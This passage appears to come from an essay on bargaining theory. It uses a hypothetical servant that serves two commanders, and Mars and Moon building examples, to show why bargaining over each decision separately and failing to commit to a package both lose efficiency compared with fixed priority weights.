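The same thing can happen to the commanders. Suppose the servant can build one thing on Mars and one on the Moon. On each, A wants an observatory and B wants a city, and an empty site is worth nothing to either. Getting its way is worth 0.9 to A on Mars and 0.1 on the Moon. For B, it is worth 0.1 on Mars and 0.9 on the Moon.

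| How they bargain | Mars | Moon | Utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately over each site | Fair coin toss | Fair coin toss | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Once over both sites | Observatory | City | 0.9, 0.9 |

The commanders lose almost half of what they could have had if they bargain over each order separately. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do not depend on the units of utility, so the fact that A cares nine times as much as B about Mars does not affect the outcome of the talks about Mars. Each commander therefore gets an equal chance of winning even what it hardly wants.

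A coin toss over Mars maximises the weighted sum only if B's priority weight is nine times A's, and a coin toss over the Moon does so only if A's is nine times B's. No single pair of weights meets both conditions, so the two coin tosses together cannot be efficient. With equal weights for both sites, the servant builds the observatory on Mars and the city on the Moon, even if it considers one site at a time. Equal weights would also lead Jenny to the option worth 9 to both theories. The main rival to the bargaining approach adds up the theories' values on a common scale. It also avoids the problem of small worlds, because it uses the same weights for every decision, provided the theories treat the decisions as separable.

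### Why the commanders must commit to the package

The good deal can also fail if the orders are signed at different times. Suppose the servant builds on Mars this year and on the Moon next year, and the commanders must sign a new joint order each time. B agrees to the observatory on Mars in return for A's promise of the city on the Moon. Once the observatory exists, A can refuse to sign the order for the city and demand a fair coin toss. A would then expect 0.95 and B 0.45. If B foresees this, it will insist on a coin toss for Mars as well, which brings both back to 0.5.

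*Multiple-Issue Bargaining and Axiomatic Solutions* (Ponsati and Watson, 1998) compares bargaining over all issues at once with settling them one at a time but implementing nothing until all are settled. Delaying implementation would stop A from taking the observatory and then going back on the deal. But commanders who expect new questions for centuries cannot wait until all are settled. They need a servant that will carry out next year's part of the package even if one commander has changed its mind.

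Heifetz and Ponsati, in *All in good time*, show that bargaining issue by issue can help people who have private information. A good deal on one issue is not tied to a bad deal on another, and a hard question does not delay an easy one. But in the laboratory experiment in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, beneficial agreements depended critically on being able to make deals on several issues together. People often traded the efficient set of issues even though they lacked information about individual ones.

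The commanders can get most of this benefit without foreseeing every order. They can bargain once over the priority weights, using the servant's best forecast of the decisions ahead, and have the servant apply the same weights to each order, adjusted for any bets. If the forecast is wrong, the policy may still be efficient, but one commander can end up with much less than it hoped for.

Suppose both commanders think there is only a 50% chance that they can build on the Moon. The package still gives A the observatory, but B gets the city only if the Moon is usable, so A expects 0.9 and B expects 0.45. Separate bargains would give them 0.475 and 0.275, so both should sign the package. If the Moon then turns out unusable, A has its observatory and B has nothing. B will want to reopen the question of Mars, and A will point out that they both accepted the risk.
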